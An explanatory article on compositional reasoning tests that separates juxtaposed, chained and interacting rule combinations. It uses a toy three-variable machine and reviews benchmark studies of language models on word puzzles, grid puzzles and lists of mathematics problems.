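# Compositional reasoning tests: rules placed side by side versus rules that interact

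## What it means for rules to run side by side, in a chain or through shared state

A compositional reasoning test combines several smaller rules or problems into one task, and the solver must work out their combined result. Psychologists give these tests to people, and machine-learning researchers give them to language models, the programs behind chatbots, to find out whether a solver who can handle each part can also handle the whole. Tasks with the same number of parts can make very different demands, depending on whether the parts interact. A candidate taking an exam with twenty unrelated questions can answer question 14 without having read question 3, but a chess player looking at a position with twenty pieces can't judge a bishop's move without considering what the rooks are doing.

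The separate rules or sub-problems in a compositional reasoning task are called sub-rules here. In a juxtaposed task, which some writers call concatenated, the sub-rules share nothing, so a solver can work out each one separately and combine the answers. In a chained task, the answer to one sub-rule is an input to the next, and later sub-rules don't affect earlier ones. In an interacting task, the sub-rules read and change the same stored values, called the shared state, so each sub-rule alters what the others do. The shared state might be a position, a counter or the cells of a grid.

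A dependency graph shows the difference. It has a point for every step of the task and an arrow wherever one step needs another's result. He, Li and colleagues (2026) use such graphs in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, with one point for each use of a skill. Their running example is building a binary search tree, a structure that keeps numbers in sorted order, from the numbers 1, 2 and 3. Inserting 2 requires the tree produced by inserting 1, and inserting 3 requires the tree after that, so the graph is a line of three points. They also assume that every graph ends in a single step that yields the answer. Unless writing the answers on the same sheet counts as a step, a juxtaposed task has no such final step, and its graph consists of separate pieces with no arrows between them.

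### One machine, three sets of rules

An example machine stores three values. The position p runs from 0 to 7 and then returns to 0 (mod 8), the counter c does the same from 0 to 4 (mod 5), and the lamp l is off (0) or on (1). It starts at (p, c, l) = (0, 1, 0) and applies three rules in order on every turn.

Under the juxtaposed rules, each turn adds 2 to p, adds 1 to c and flips l. No rule depends on another rule's value, so each value has its own formula. After t turns, p is 2t mod 8, c is (1 + t) mod 5 and l is t mod 2. The solver can therefore find the state after seven turns without running the machine, by computing 14 mod 8, 8 mod 5 and 7 mod 2, which gives (6,3,1).

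In a chained version, p gains 2, c gains the new p, and l flips if the new c is odd. The position now affects the counter and the counter affects the lamp, but no variable affects an earlier one in the chain. A solver can write out all seven positions, use them to find all seven counter values, and then work out the lamp.

The interacting rules are that p gains c, then l flips if p is odd, then c gains 1 if l is on.

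| Turn | Juxtaposed (p,c,l) | Chained (p,c,l) | Interacting (p,c,l) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0,1,0) | (0,1,0) | (0,1,0) |
| 1 | (2,2,1) | (2,3,1) | (1,2,1) |
| 2 | (4,3,0) | (4,2,1) | (3,2,0) |
| 3 | (6,4,1) | (6,3,0) | (5,3,1) |
| 4 | (0,0,0) | (0,3,1) | (0,4,1) |
| 5 | (2,1,1) | (2,0,1) | (4,0,1) |
| 6 | (4,2,0) | (4,4,1) | (4,1,1) |
| 7 | (6,3,1) | (6,0,1) | (5,1,0) |
| Steps in all | 21 | 21 | 21 |
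| Steps on the longest path | 7 | 9 | 21 |

With the interacting rules, a solver can't work out all the positions before starting on the counters, because each new position depends on the previous counter, which depended on the previous lamp, which depended on the previous position. In a diagram with one point per rule that leaves out each value's dependence on its own past, the juxtaposed version has three points and no arrows. The chained version is position → counter → lamp. The interacting version is a ring, position → lamp → counter → position, which unrolls over seven turns into one line through all 21 steps.

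Starting the counter at 2 instead of 1 shows the same thing. Under the juxtaposed rules, the final counter becomes 4 and nothing else changes. Under the interacting rules, the run has almost nothing in common with the original. The position goes 2, 4, 6, 0, 2, 4, 6. Because it is never odd, the lamp never comes on and the counter never advances, so the machine ends at (6,2,0).

Published labels do not always match these definitions. He and colleagues use "multi-skill chain" for a series of insertions and deletions on one list. Starting from [1, 2, 3], inserting 4 at position 2 (counting from 0), deleting position 0 and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. Doing the deletion first gives [2, 5, 3, 4]. Both operations read and change the same list, so by these definitions the task is interacting, even though its steps run in sequence.

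### Depth and work

The last two rows of the table, work and depth, matter most for telling these tasks apart. Work is the total number of steps, even if a solver could do some of them at the same time. Depth is the number of steps on the longest path through the dependency graph. Both measures come from the study of programs that run on many processors, and Blelloch and Maggs define them this way in *Parallel Algorithms*. Westrick (2025), in *The Work-Span Cost Model*, calls depth "span" and gives the rules for combining two computations. If one follows the other, both work and span add up. If they run side by side, the work still adds up, but the span is the larger of the two spans, plus one step to start them both.

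A task with many steps is not necessarily deep. Adding eight numbers with a running total takes seven additions, each of which depends on the one before. Blelloch and Maggs describe adding the numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. This also takes seven additions, but only three rounds, and for n numbers the number of rounds grows only as the logarithm of n. The depth of a task should therefore mean its depth under the best known method. The juxtaposed machine's seven turns can be reduced to three short formulas, so its depth is less than 7. The figure of 21 for the interacting machine is likewise the depth of following the rules turn by turn, and some tasks with shared state also allow shortcuts.

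With these terms in place, the argument against reading too much into a juxtaposed test is short.

1. Suppose a task has k sub-rules that share nothing, and that sub-rule number i takes w_i steps of work and has depth d_i.
2. Hand each sub-rule, with its starting value, to a different solver, and forbid the solvers to communicate.
3. Every solver can finish, because nothing in its own rule refers to anything it cannot see. A clerk then copies the k answers onto one sheet.
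4. The work of the whole is w_1 + w_2 + … + w_k. The depth is the largest of the d_i.
5. Adding one more sub-rule, if it is no deeper than the deepest already there, therefore adds work and leaves the depth where it was.
6. So a group can produce a perfect composite answer although none of its members ever considered two rules together, and the answer cannot be evidence that anyone did.

Suppose solvers divide the work on the interacting machine in the same way. The solver in charge of the position can complete turn 1 but then has to ask for the counter's current value, even after being given all three starting values.

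Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025), in *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, use Sudoku to illustrate the contrast. Many easy puzzles may take as much computation in total as one hard puzzle, but extra processors speed up only the easy puzzles, because each blank in the hard puzzle depends on the others. They call the collection of easy puzzles "wide" and the hard puzzle "deep". They offer this as a parable, and it is best read as one, because their formal claims concern problems in general and in the worst case. They allow that particular instances of a deep problem may have a parallel solution.

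*Compositional Reasoning with Transformers, RNNs, and Chain of Thought* (Yehudai, Amsel and Bruna, 2025) gives a more exact result for questions shaped like trees. In (6 + 2) · (4 − 5), for example, a solver can work out the two brackets at the same time but needs both results before multiplying. The paper proves that a transformer (the type of neural network behind most language models) with L − 1 layers can answer every question of this family whose tree has depth L or less. The number of layers does not depend on how many sub-questions the tree holds, because one layer answers all the sub-questions at the same level together.

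Adding rules side by side does make more work for a solver that takes one step at a time, whether a person with a pencil or a model that writes out its reasoning. For such models, the construction in Yehudai and colleagues takes a number of written tokens (word fragments) proportional to the size of the whole tree. Juxtaposed tasks can therefore be hard in the way that a long list of sums is hard, and a solver may fail them because it tires, loses its place or runs out of room.

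Models also don't always match their effort to the structure of a problem. In *When Reasoning Meets Its Laws*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) made 250 pairs of mathematics questions from different subjects by placing one question after the other. They argued that an ideal solver's effort on each pair would equal the sum of its effort on the two questions separately. The eleven models they tested missed that sum by an average of 32% to 53%, depending on the model.

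The argument in six steps assumes that someone has already split the task. A solver who receives the three juxtaposed rules in writing sees at once that they are separate, but one who sees only the record of the run does not. In that record the lamp is on exactly when the position is 2 or 6, so "the lamp depends on the position" fits all seven turns as well as "the lamp flips every turn". Only a run from another starting point, such as one with the lamp already on, would distinguish the two. Until the solver knows that the values are independent, it has to consider 8 × 5 × 2 = 80 combined states instead of 8 + 5 + 2 = 15 single values. When a puzzle's rules are hidden, finding them may therefore require thinking about several at once, even if carrying them out does not.

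### New combinations are not the same as depth

Compositional generalisation means handling new combinations of parts learned separately or in other combinations. Whether a test requires it depends on the examples the solver trained on, while depth is a property of the task regardless of training. Writers often discuss the two together, but a well-known set of test commands shows how different they can be.

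*Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) introduced SCAN, a collection of 20,910 commands in a tiny fragment of English, each paired with the sequence of actions it stands for. For example, "jump opposite left and walk thrice" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP WALK WALK WALK. The rule for "and" is translate(x and y) = translate(x) translate(y), which translates each half separately and writes the results next to each other. "Thrice" writes the same segment three times. Neither half alters the other. The learner doesn't need to know which way the walker is facing, since "walk left" becomes LTURN WALK whatever came before it, although the direction would matter if the question were where the walker ends up. The grammar has no recursion, and a command has at most four levels (an action, a direction, a repetition and a joining word), but the output can be as long as 48 actions.

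SCAN was still hard for the networks of its day under some choices of training commands. When Lake and Baroni split the commands at random, their best network got 99.8% of the new ones right. *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019) suggests why. A test command under that split might be "look around left twice and jump right twice", and the training data contain both halves, alone and in other pairings. When training included "jump" only as a single-word command and the test used it in commands such as "jump twice", the best network got 1.2% right, although the commands were no deeper than before. A third split trained the networks on commands with outputs of up to 22 actions and tested them on commands with longer outputs. The best score was 20.8%, even though the test commands had no more levels than the longest training commands.

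*A Survey on Compositional Learning of AI Models* (Sinha, Premsri and Kordjamshidi, 2024) uses "systematicity" for the ability to handle new combinations of known parts and "productivity" for the ability to handle inputs longer than any in training. Neither term refers to depth. SCAN may not measure even systematicity well. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) found that models which did well on it did not necessarily do well on the reverse task of recovering the command from the actions. The SCAN scores come from small recurrent networks from 2017 and are little evidence about present models, but the design of the test has not changed. A model that fails on "jump twice" has failed to extract a very shallow rule from examples.

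The opposite case is just as easy to build. If we train a network on seven-turn runs of the interacting machine from every one of its 80 states, then test it on the same runs, the test has whatever depth the machine has but contains no new combinations.

### The product baseline

Test-setters need some idea of what score to expect if combining the parts causes no trouble of its own. The usual answer is the product baseline. Suppose a solver gets one sub-problem right 90% of the time and another 80% of the time when each comes alone. Write A for "the first part is right" and B for "the second part is right". By the ordinary rules of probability,

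P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A).

The baseline assumes that the solver does as well on the second part after getting the first part right as it does on the second part alone, so P(B given A) equals P(B). If P(A) is 0.9 and P(B) is 0.8, the expected score is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72.

The derivation doesn't depend on how the parts are joined, and researchers apply the same formula to both juxtaposed and chained tasks. Zhang and colleagues use it for their juxtaposed pairs, with 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 as the example. Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal*, use it for chained pairs of school arithmetic problems, in which the answer to the first question replaces a number in the second. A mistake in the first question spoils the second answer as well, but this doesn't lower the predicted score, because an attempt passes only if both answers are right and has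 therefore already failed. The baseline predicts a total score of 72% for both kinds of task.

The two kinds come apart when the examiner marks each part separately. Out of 100 attempts, and leaving aside lucky answers to the second part after a wrong first, the same solver should produce:

| | Juxtaposed | Chained |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts right | 72 | 72 |
| Only the first right | 18 | 18 |
| Only the second right | 8 | 0 |
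| Neither right | 2 | 10 |
| Score on the first part | 90 | 90 |
| Score on the second part | 80 | 72 |

The solver fails the first part ten times in each task. In those attempts, it gets the second part right eight times in the juxtaposed task and never in the chained task. The average score across parts is 85% for the juxtaposed task and 81% for the chained task. The whole difference comes from attempts with only the second part right, which all-or-nothing scoring counts as failures.

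For longer tasks, the baseline is the single-step success rate raised to the power of the number of steps. If a turn-by-turn solver gets each of the machine's 21 steps right 99% of the time, it should finish without a mistake in 0.99^21, or about 81%, of runs. This figure is again the same for all three sets of rules. *h1* (2025), a paper on training models to reason through longer chains, calls this view "overly optimistic" for linked problems and adds a second factor at each step for the chance that the solver tracks its intermediate values correctly. If that chance were 98% per step, the 81% would fall to about 53% with no change in the solver's skill at single steps.

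Much therefore depends on the assumption that a model does as well on the second part after a correct first part as it does on the second part alone, and the evidence is that this assumption often fails. Hosseini and colleagues compared success on the same second question in three settings: by itself, beside an unrelated first question, and after a first question whose answer it needed and which the model had got right. Adding an unrelated question did little harm, but needing the first answer reduced success considerably more, at least in several 2024 models. This is the most direct test of the assumption because it holds the second question fixed and excludes attempts where the first answer was wrong.

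Training experiments are consistent with this. He et al. trained a four-billion-parameter model on either single operations or whole sequences of them. Training on sequences improved performance on both, while training on single operations improved performance on those but often did little for sequences. The experiments excluded models with heavy prior training in reasoning, so the size of the effect may not carry over to stronger models.

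Success rates on juxtaposed tasks can also differ from the baseline. On pairs of unrelated questions, the eleven models tested by Zhang and colleagues departed widely from the product of their success rates on the separate questions. Some of that is sampling noise, since each question had eight attempts, and a careful test also has to allow for other statistical faults in the baseline. Some departures are upward. In one example from the same paper, DeepSeek-R1 got a squaring question right 38% of the time and a question that asked it to add and then square 50% of the time, although the product of its success rates on the two steps could not exceed 38%.

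Some researchers therefore count individual cases instead of comparing rates. The compositionality gap is how often a solver gets every part right separately but still fails the composite task. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) defines it for two steps, f and then g, as the share of examples on which a model gets from x to f(x) and from f(x) to g(f(x)), but not from x to g(f(x)). Marking errors can inflate the count. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that 33% to 48% of its groups of mathematics problems showed such a gap, depending on the model. Excluding cases caused by errors in the grading or the answer key lowered the range to 24% to 37%.

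## Word and string puzzles: rules for separate parts and rules for the same part

Word puzzles suit this comparison because each rule can be trivial, so most of the difficulty lies in combining them. In *Do Large Language Models Have Compositional Ability?*, Xu, Shi and Liang (2024) seem to have made the first direct comparison. They took eight simple rules, such as writing a word in capitals or adding one to a number, put ten worked examples in a language model's prompt, and asked the model to combine two rules.

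An asterisk means capitalize, and a pair of brackets means swap. The tasks combine such rules in two ways. A task composed "by parts" applies each rule to a different part of the input, so the model turns x and y into f(x), g(y). A task composed "by steps" applies both rules to the same input, so the answer is f(g(x)).

| Task | Examples in the prompt | Test input | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
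| By parts: capitalise, add one | `435` → `436`; `cow` → `COW` | `684 cat` | `685 CAT` |
| By steps: capitalise, swap | `* apple` → `APPLE`; `( farm frog )` → `frog farm` | `( * bell * ford )` | `FORD BELL` |
| The same, with combined examples | `(* good * zebra )` → `ZEBRA GOOD` | `(* bicycle * add )` | `ADD BICYCLE` |

Llama 2 70B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, had almost no trouble with `684 cat` but had great difficulty with `( * bell * ford )`. GPT-4 and Claude 3 also failed on the paper's capitalise-and-swap example.

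| Pair (Llama 2 70B, % correct) | Each rule alone | Combination, after separate examples | Combination, after combined examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capitalise, add one (by parts) | 99 and 100 | 97 | 100 |
| Capitalise, swap | 100 and 100 | 37 | 100 |
| Capitalise, add two number words | 99 and 99 | 44 | 100 |
| Swap, past tense | 100 and 99 | 62 | 98 |
| Swap, opposite | 100 and 65 | 0 | 37 |
| Remainder, sum plus one | 43 and 90 | 1 | 12 |

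The other by-parts pair, past tense with add-one, reached 80% on the same model.

Model size had a mixed effect. On capitalise-and-add-one, the Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters scored 74%, 69% and 97%. On capitalise-and-swap, they scored 7%, 1% and 37%. In the older Llama 1 family, the 13-billion model scored 30% on capitalise-and-swap and the 65-billion model scored 13%. Xu and colleagues concluded that scale generally doesn't help with by-steps tasks, but results in their appendix weaken this conclusion, because the newer Llama 3 scored 52% on capitalise-and-swap with 8 billion parameters and 72% with 70 billion.

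The scoring also slightly favours by-parts tasks. According to the appendix, accuracy is the number of matching words divided by the length of the correct answer. A model that capitalises but doesn't add one writes `684 CAT` and scores half, while a model that swaps but doesn't capitalise writes `ford bell` and scores zero. This barely affects the main result, since an average of 97% on two-word answers means that at least 94% were completely right. But with the smallest Llama 2 model's average of 74%, as few as 48% of answers could have been completely right.

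### Why separate features might be easier

Xu and colleagues explain the pattern with a much simplified network, a single layer of linear attention. Attention is the operation by which a transformer weighs the earlier parts of a prompt against the current input. Leaving out constants, this layer answers a query by adding up the labels of the examples, each multiplied by the similarity (the dot product) between that example's input and the query:

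prediction = Σ label_i × (input_i · query).

Their illustration has four features (red, blue, circle, square) and a label with two places, one for colour and one for shape. A red example is (1,0,0,0) with the label (1,0), and a circle example is (0,0,1,0) with the label (0,1). A red circle, (1,0,1,0), has a similarity of 1 to each, so the layer outputs (1,0) + (0,1) = (1,1), which stands for "red" and "circle". This is the right answer, even though the examples included no red circle.

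This works because the colour examples contain nothing in the shape features and the shape examples contain nothing in the colour features. Xu and colleagues call this condition "confined support". They prove that if it holds and the two sets of features are nearly uncorrelated, then with high probability the accuracy from both sets of examples is at least the sum of the accuracies from each set alone.

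The arrangement fails when there is overlap. Suppose the colour examples are a red square, labelled red, and a blue circle, labelled blue. A blue square matches the first in shape and the second in colour, so it is equally similar to both. The two labels cancel, and the layer's output does not identify the colour.

The theory supports weaker conclusions than the paper draws from it. Its negative result shows only that some setting exists in which overlapping examples of both rules do no better than examples of one, not that overlapping tasks fail in general. Xu and colleagues also infer from the nature of the real tasks and the models' scores that these tasks have confined support, but do not measure it inside the models. Most importantly, the composite task in the theory always has one output per rule, and no rule works on another rule's result, so the theory does not cover compositions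 of the form f(g(x)).

### Overlapping input is not interaction

Neither capitalising nor swapping needs the other's result, so they can be done in either order. Capitalising first gives `BELL FORD` and then `FORD BELL`, while swapping first gives `ford bell` and then `FORD BELL`. One rule sets the case of the letters and the other sets the order of the words. Two solvers could each apply one rule without communicating, one reporting "capitals" and the other "second word first". The task is therefore juxtaposed, although the phrase "by steps" suggests a chained one. Unlike in capitalise-and-add-one, both rules apply to the same words, but they share this input without interacting.

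The same holds for swapping combined with past tense or with opposites. When the task is to add two number words and capitalise the total, one solver can still find the number while another determines the letter case. This task looks more like a chain because nobody can write `FIFTY-THREE` before adding thirty-seven and sixteen.

Order matters only in the arithmetic pair. In `8 # 9 @ 7`, # means "add, then add one more" and @ means "take the remainder". Doing # first gives 18, which leaves a remainder of 4 when divided by 7. Doing @ first gives 2, and 8 + 2 + 1 is 11. Xu and colleagues accept both answers. Every model scored near zero on this pair, but the result is poor evidence about composition. Llama 2 70B took remainders correctly only 43% of the time when tested on that alone. The product baseline is 0.43 × 0.90, or about 39%, so the observed 1% suggests some further difficulty. But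 combined examples, which show exactly what to do, raised the score only to 12%, so the model was also failing at the arithmetic itself.

The 2024 results compare rules for separate parts with rules for the same part, and provide almost no evidence about interacting tasks. With combined examples in the prompt, the model that had scored 37% on capitalise-and-swap scored 100%, so it could carry out the combination. It had failed to infer, from examples of each rule alone, that the two marks together call for both rules. The notation may have contributed to this, because each half of `684 cat` looks just like one of the examples, whereas asterisks inside brackets appear in none of them. Xu and colleagues report that written instructions did little for the open models but helped ChatGPT and Claude 3, though they did not measure by how much.

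### What goes wrong in the inference

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?*, followed this up with twelve open models and nine pairs built from the same rules. Their prompts mixed examples of each rule alone with examples of the combination. Accuracy rose with more combined examples but usually fell with more examples of the single rules. Llama 13B's average accuracy fell by 7.5% as the number of examples per rule rose from 2 to 30.

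The wrong answers suggest why, since models often applied only one of the two rules. The more examples of a rule the prompt contained, the more often they applied that rule alone. They seem to have treated the query as another instance of whichever kind of example it resembled, and the resemblance depended largely on the symbols. When Liu and colleagues replaced the symbols in the combined examples and the query with unrelated ones, adding single-rule examples made little difference.

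Writing out the intermediate step did not reliably help. In one puzzle, `*` means "replace each word with its opposite" and `#` means "swap the words". Given `* Grow Respect #`, a model correctly wrote `Shrink Disrespect #` but then wrote `Respect Grow` instead of `Disrespect Shrink`. It had swapped the words and taken their opposites a second time. With 30 examples of each rule and two of the combination, worked steps lowered the average score of five of the twelve models.

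Liu and colleagues got better results by numbering the steps and rewriting every single-rule example as a combined example with a gap. A swap example, for instance, began with "Step1: ???" and filled in steps 2 and 3. This layout gave the best average for ten of the twelve models. Llama 2 70B scored 80.8% with plain examples, 77.6% with ordinary worked steps and 87.2% with the numbered layout.

In their mathematical argument for the numbering, they count the possibilities a learner has to exclude. With |H| candidate rules and T steps, there are |H|^T possible sequences. If a learner treats each sequence as one unknown rule, the number of examples it needs grows with ln(|H|^T) = T ln|H|. If it knows which step each example belongs to, it can identify the steps one at a time, and for a fixed risk of error the number of examples it needs grows only with ln|H| + ln T. The proof concerns an idealised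 learner, but in both the proof and the experiment the central problem is assigning examples to steps.

None of the nine pairs has rules that change each other. The follow-up counts capitalise-then-swap and swap-then-capitalise as two tasks, although their answers are identical, and it leaves out the remainder pair. Its findings are therefore also about inferring a combination of rules, not tracking an interaction between them.

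Combined examples can matter in training too. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes a model that learned from two-part problems in modular arithmetic and then improved on problems with three to five parts through reinforcement learning (training by reward for correct answers). When the earlier training included no two-part problems, the same reinforcement learning brought no improvement, even though the model had the separate skills. The paper notes a tension with 2025 work by Yuan and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning did teach a model to combine skills it already had.

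### Four letters and a grid

If inference is the difficulty, it should vary even among tasks whose rules are equally independent. Xu, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Investigating More Explainable and Partition-Free Compositionality Estimation for LLMs*, provide such a case. They define a compositional function as one that transforms K independent components separately and then assembles the results:

f(x) = g(φ₁(c₁), …, φ_K(c_K)).

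In the terms used here, that is a definition of a juxtaposed task.

Their puzzle turns a string of four letters into a 4 × 4 grid of dots and asterisks. The first letter is A or B, the second C or D, the third E or F, and the fourth G or H. Each letter controls four cells of its own, and all four change when the letter changes. The model receives all 16 strings with their grids and must write a program that reproduces them. In the "Horizontal" setting, each letter controls a row. In the other settings, it controls a 2 × 2 block, a column or four random cells.

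A solver can work out every version the same way, by comparing the grid for ACEG with the grids for BCEG, ADEG, ACFG and ACEH and noting which cells change each time. The dependency graph is also the same in every version.

Xu, Wang and Wang score a program by the size of the lookup table equivalent to it. A table that treats the letters separately has eight entries, each linking one letter to four cells, for a size of 8 × 5 = 40. A table that lists all 16 strings with their complete grids has a size of 16 × 20 = 320. Each wrong grid adds 20 to the size. The score is 100 for a size of 40 and falls to 0 at 320.

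| Model | Rows | Blocks | Columns | Random cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 95.7 | 57.1 | 27.3 | 0.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.9 | 43.0 | 30.4 | 10.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.8 | 7.6 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

These are models from 2024 and early 2025, and the first three write out their reasoning before answering. A language model receives the grid as text, line by line, which keeps the cells of a row together but separates the cells of a column. The authors suggest this is why rows were easiest. Just shuffling which letter controls which row cut DeepSeek-R1's score from 89.8 to 26.5 and o3-mini's from 95.7 to 73.2.

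When Xu, Wang and Wang described the rules in words, even for random cells, QwQ-Plus and the reasoning version of DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a correct program every time. As with capitalise-and-swap, the models could apply a combination of rules that they had failed to work out themselves. But the program score understates what they could infer. After seeing eight of the grids, DeepSeek-V3.2 predicted unseen grids correctly 100% of the time for rows, 87% for blocks, 53% for columns and 30% for random cells, while its program scores for the same settings were 64.5, 1.9, 0 and 0.

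A mixed version tested whether a hard part of the puzzle interferes with an easy one. Two rows followed the Horizontal pattern and the other cells were random. If a model handled the two portions independently, its score should be at least the average of its scores on the pure versions. o3-mini scored 30.6 points above that average, but DeepSeek-R1 scored 17.5 points below it.

### Same field, different order

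*When Skills Fail to Compose* (2026) more cleanly separates whether two edits change the same field from whether their order matters. It uses six edits, each to a record's name or total, which make 30 ordered pairs. In 18 pairs, the edits change different fields. In six, both change the name and the order makes no difference. In the other six, both change the total and the order matters. The experimenters gave Qwen2.5 models written instructions for both edits in one prompt and compared the results with those from applying the edits in two separate calls.

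With the 7-billion-parameter model, a single call came within ten points of two calls on 17 pairs of rules, and in 16 of those the two rules changed different fields. All six order-dependent pairs did clearly worse in one call. At most one of the six name pairs came within ten points, so sharing a field seems to have caused trouble even where order didn't matter. This comparison is suggestive at best, because the experimenters split the pairs this way after seeing the results, and edits to names and totals may differ in other ways.

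Another part of the same study shows that a failure to combine can have a cause outside the task. The models learned each operation as a soft prompt, a short block of trained numbers placed in front of the input while the model stays fixed. Pairs of these blocks averaged at most 7.6% correct when used in one call and at least 88.2% when used over two calls. The one-call failures occurred whether the operations acted on different fields or the same one, and whether or not the order of the digit operations mattered. Training a block next to its partner raised the median to 98.0% on the smallest model. Replacing that partner with another block that performed the same operation just as well alone cut the median to 12.7%. The replacement did not change the task, so the task's structure cannot explain the drop.

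### Longer chains and newer models

Later string tests do build real chains, mostly from functions that Yuan and colleagues introduced in 2025. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) nests them, as in f₇(f₁₁(x), f₃(x)), where f₁₁ and f₃ work separately and f₇ takes both results as input. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) uses chains of four or five functions and keeps only those in which every function changes the final answer. This removes steps that have no effect, but it doesn't guarantee that the order matters. For example, capitalising a string and reversing it would pass, though the two operations are as independent as capitalising and swapping.

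Strings are also difficult in themselves. *Debugging code world models* (2026) tested a model trained to predict what a program does as it runs, using only string functions that the model got right at least 90% of the time alone. Its average accuracy on these single functions was 95.3%, but it fell to 75% on chains of two and 25% on chains of five, where the product baseline is 0.953^5, or about 79%. The same model got everything right on chains of five functions over numbers, lists and other kinds of data, so chaining alone cannot account for the 25%. The paper attributes the low score to the way the model represents strings. A low score on a word puzzle may therefore be due more to difficulty with letters than to difficulty combining rules.

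Neither the 2024 comparison nor its follow-up included a model as recent as GPT-5, so the 37% for capitalise-and-swap should not be taken as a measure of what models can do now. Reasoning had narrowed the gap by 2025. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* measured the compositionality gap on four two-step tasks, such as finding a word's opposite and translating it into Spanish. The gap was 49% for GPT-4o and 18% for o4-mini, a reasoning model of the same generation.

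The closest results for a current model come from a visual task. *RuleForge* (2026) asks models to write programs that generate scenes obeying a given visual rule. GPT-6-Sol satisfied 85.4% of the familiar rules and 83.4% of the held-out combinations, while the older and smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite satisfied 30.4% and 20.8%. The held-out combinations were new to the models the experimenters trained, but may not have been new to GPT-6-Sol, which was also given the rules. One of the trained models did much worse when it had to infer the rule. Its score on familiar rules fell from 79.4% with the correct rule to 38.7% with its own guess, and its score on held-out combinations fell from 50.1% to 21.2%.

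## Mathematics problems: listed together or linked by their answers

Many failures on the word puzzles came from having to infer the rules. Mathematics problems mostly avoid this, because each one states what the solver has to find. They also have known answers, so researchers can make a harder test out of old problems. They can list several unrelated problems in one prompt, which makes a juxtaposed task, or replace a number in each later problem with the answer to the one before, which makes a chained task.

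### Unrelated problems in one prompt

*REST* (Pan, Pei and colleagues, 2025) turns seven existing benchmarks into juxtaposed tests. Each prompt contains several consecutive questions from a benchmark and an instruction to answer them one by one. The benchmark's list of questions wraps round at the end, so every question appears once in every position. One of the benchmarks is AIME24, the 30 problems from the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a difficult competition for school students. Its prompts contain up to five problems.

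The test marks each question separately and averages the results, so a model that answers three out of five questions correctly gets 60% for that prompt. If the other questions in a prompt made no difference, the average score would stay the same however many there were, so the expected drop is zero. All-or-nothing marking would lower the expected score, because a model that solves 81.7% of problems should get all five right only about 36% of the time (0.817^5).

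DeepSeek-R1 fell far below its single-problem score:

| Problems per prompt (DeepSeek-R1, % correct per problem) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME24 | 81.7 | 66.7 | 57.8 | 54.2 | 31.3 |
| AIME25 | 68.8 | 55.0 | 40.0 | 31.7 | 22.0 |

In the headline AIME24 result, a fall from 81.7% to 52.5%, the lower figure is the average for two to five problems at once. On GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, the same model scored 96.2% on single problems and 95.8% on twelve at once, so the number of problems alone doesn't cause the AIME24 drop.

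A failure to reason across the problems can't explain poor results on lists, since the problems share nothing. The cause must lie in how the model handles a long task, and Pan and colleagues mainly blame overthinking, which is reasoning at length after it has stopped being useful. They split the AIME24 responses by question and counted the tokens in each part. R1-Qwen-7B, a small model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output, did badly on lists and used a large share of its tokens on the first question. DeepSeek-R1 did better and wrote less about the first question when others followed it, but it sometimes stopped after answering only that question.

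Other results fit this account. Accuracy was highest for questions near the start of the list, and models did better when the easy questions came first. Models trained to reason briefly also lost less accuracy when given several problems at once. Efficient-R1-7B, one such model, scored 88.2% on single problems from MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, while R1-Qwen-7B scored 93.0%. With nine problems per prompt, Efficient-R1-7B scored 66.0% and R1-Qwen-7B scored 49.4%.

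It is less clear how overthinking lowers accuracy. One suggestion is that long reasoning about early questions leaves too few tokens for later ones. But when the experimenters raised the limit from 32,000 tokens to 128,000, R1-Qwen-7B's average on AIME24 lists went from 16.5% to 16.2%, and a 32-billion-parameter version went from 52.5% to 52.8%. Scores should have risen more if running out of tokens were the main problem. Pan and colleagues also suggest that long early reasoning acts as noise that disrupts what follows, which a higher limit would not fix.

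Some of the drop in scores on listed problems probably has little to do with mathematics. Nemotron-Nano-8B fell from 91.4% on single GSM8K problems to 18.7% on twelve at once, yet it scored 82.2% on lists of nine MATH500 problems, which are much harder. The marking method also affects scores. R1-Qwen-7B gained about four points on MATH500 lists when a language model, rather than a fixed rule, extracted its answers.

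Pan and colleagues give two reasons for testing models this way. First, it makes old benchmarks useful again. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter R1 models scored almost the same on single MATH500 problems (93.0% and 94.6%), but averaged 66.8% and 89.0% on lists. Second, in practice, people ask for several things at once. A tutoring system may have to answer a student's new question while correcting an earlier misconception, and a support system may receive several complaints in one message.

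The second argument is better. A wider spread of scores is useful only if it reflects something worth knowing. A user who pastes in five questions does want five answers, which is a reason to measure how well a model manages its workload. But in the tutoring example, the misconception may well affect the new question, and a list of unrelated problems does not test how a model handles that.

### Effort, token limits and unrelated pairs

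LoRe, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, includes 250 pairs of unrelated problems. Models' effort on these pairs was often far from the sum of their effort on the separate problems. Bigger models were not consistently closer. An 80-billion-parameter Qwen3 model missed the sum by 41% on average, and R1-Qwen-7B missed it by 34%. Two models trained specifically to control the length of their reasoning still missed by about a third. The measure ignores direction, so these averages do not show whether a model spent too much or too little effort on the pairs.

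Liu, Wang and colleagues' *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (October 2026) used the same 250 pairs. A model had 10,240 tokens to answer both problems in one response, but 10,240 for each problem when it solved them in stages. Any comparison between the two procedures is therefore partly a comparison between token limits.

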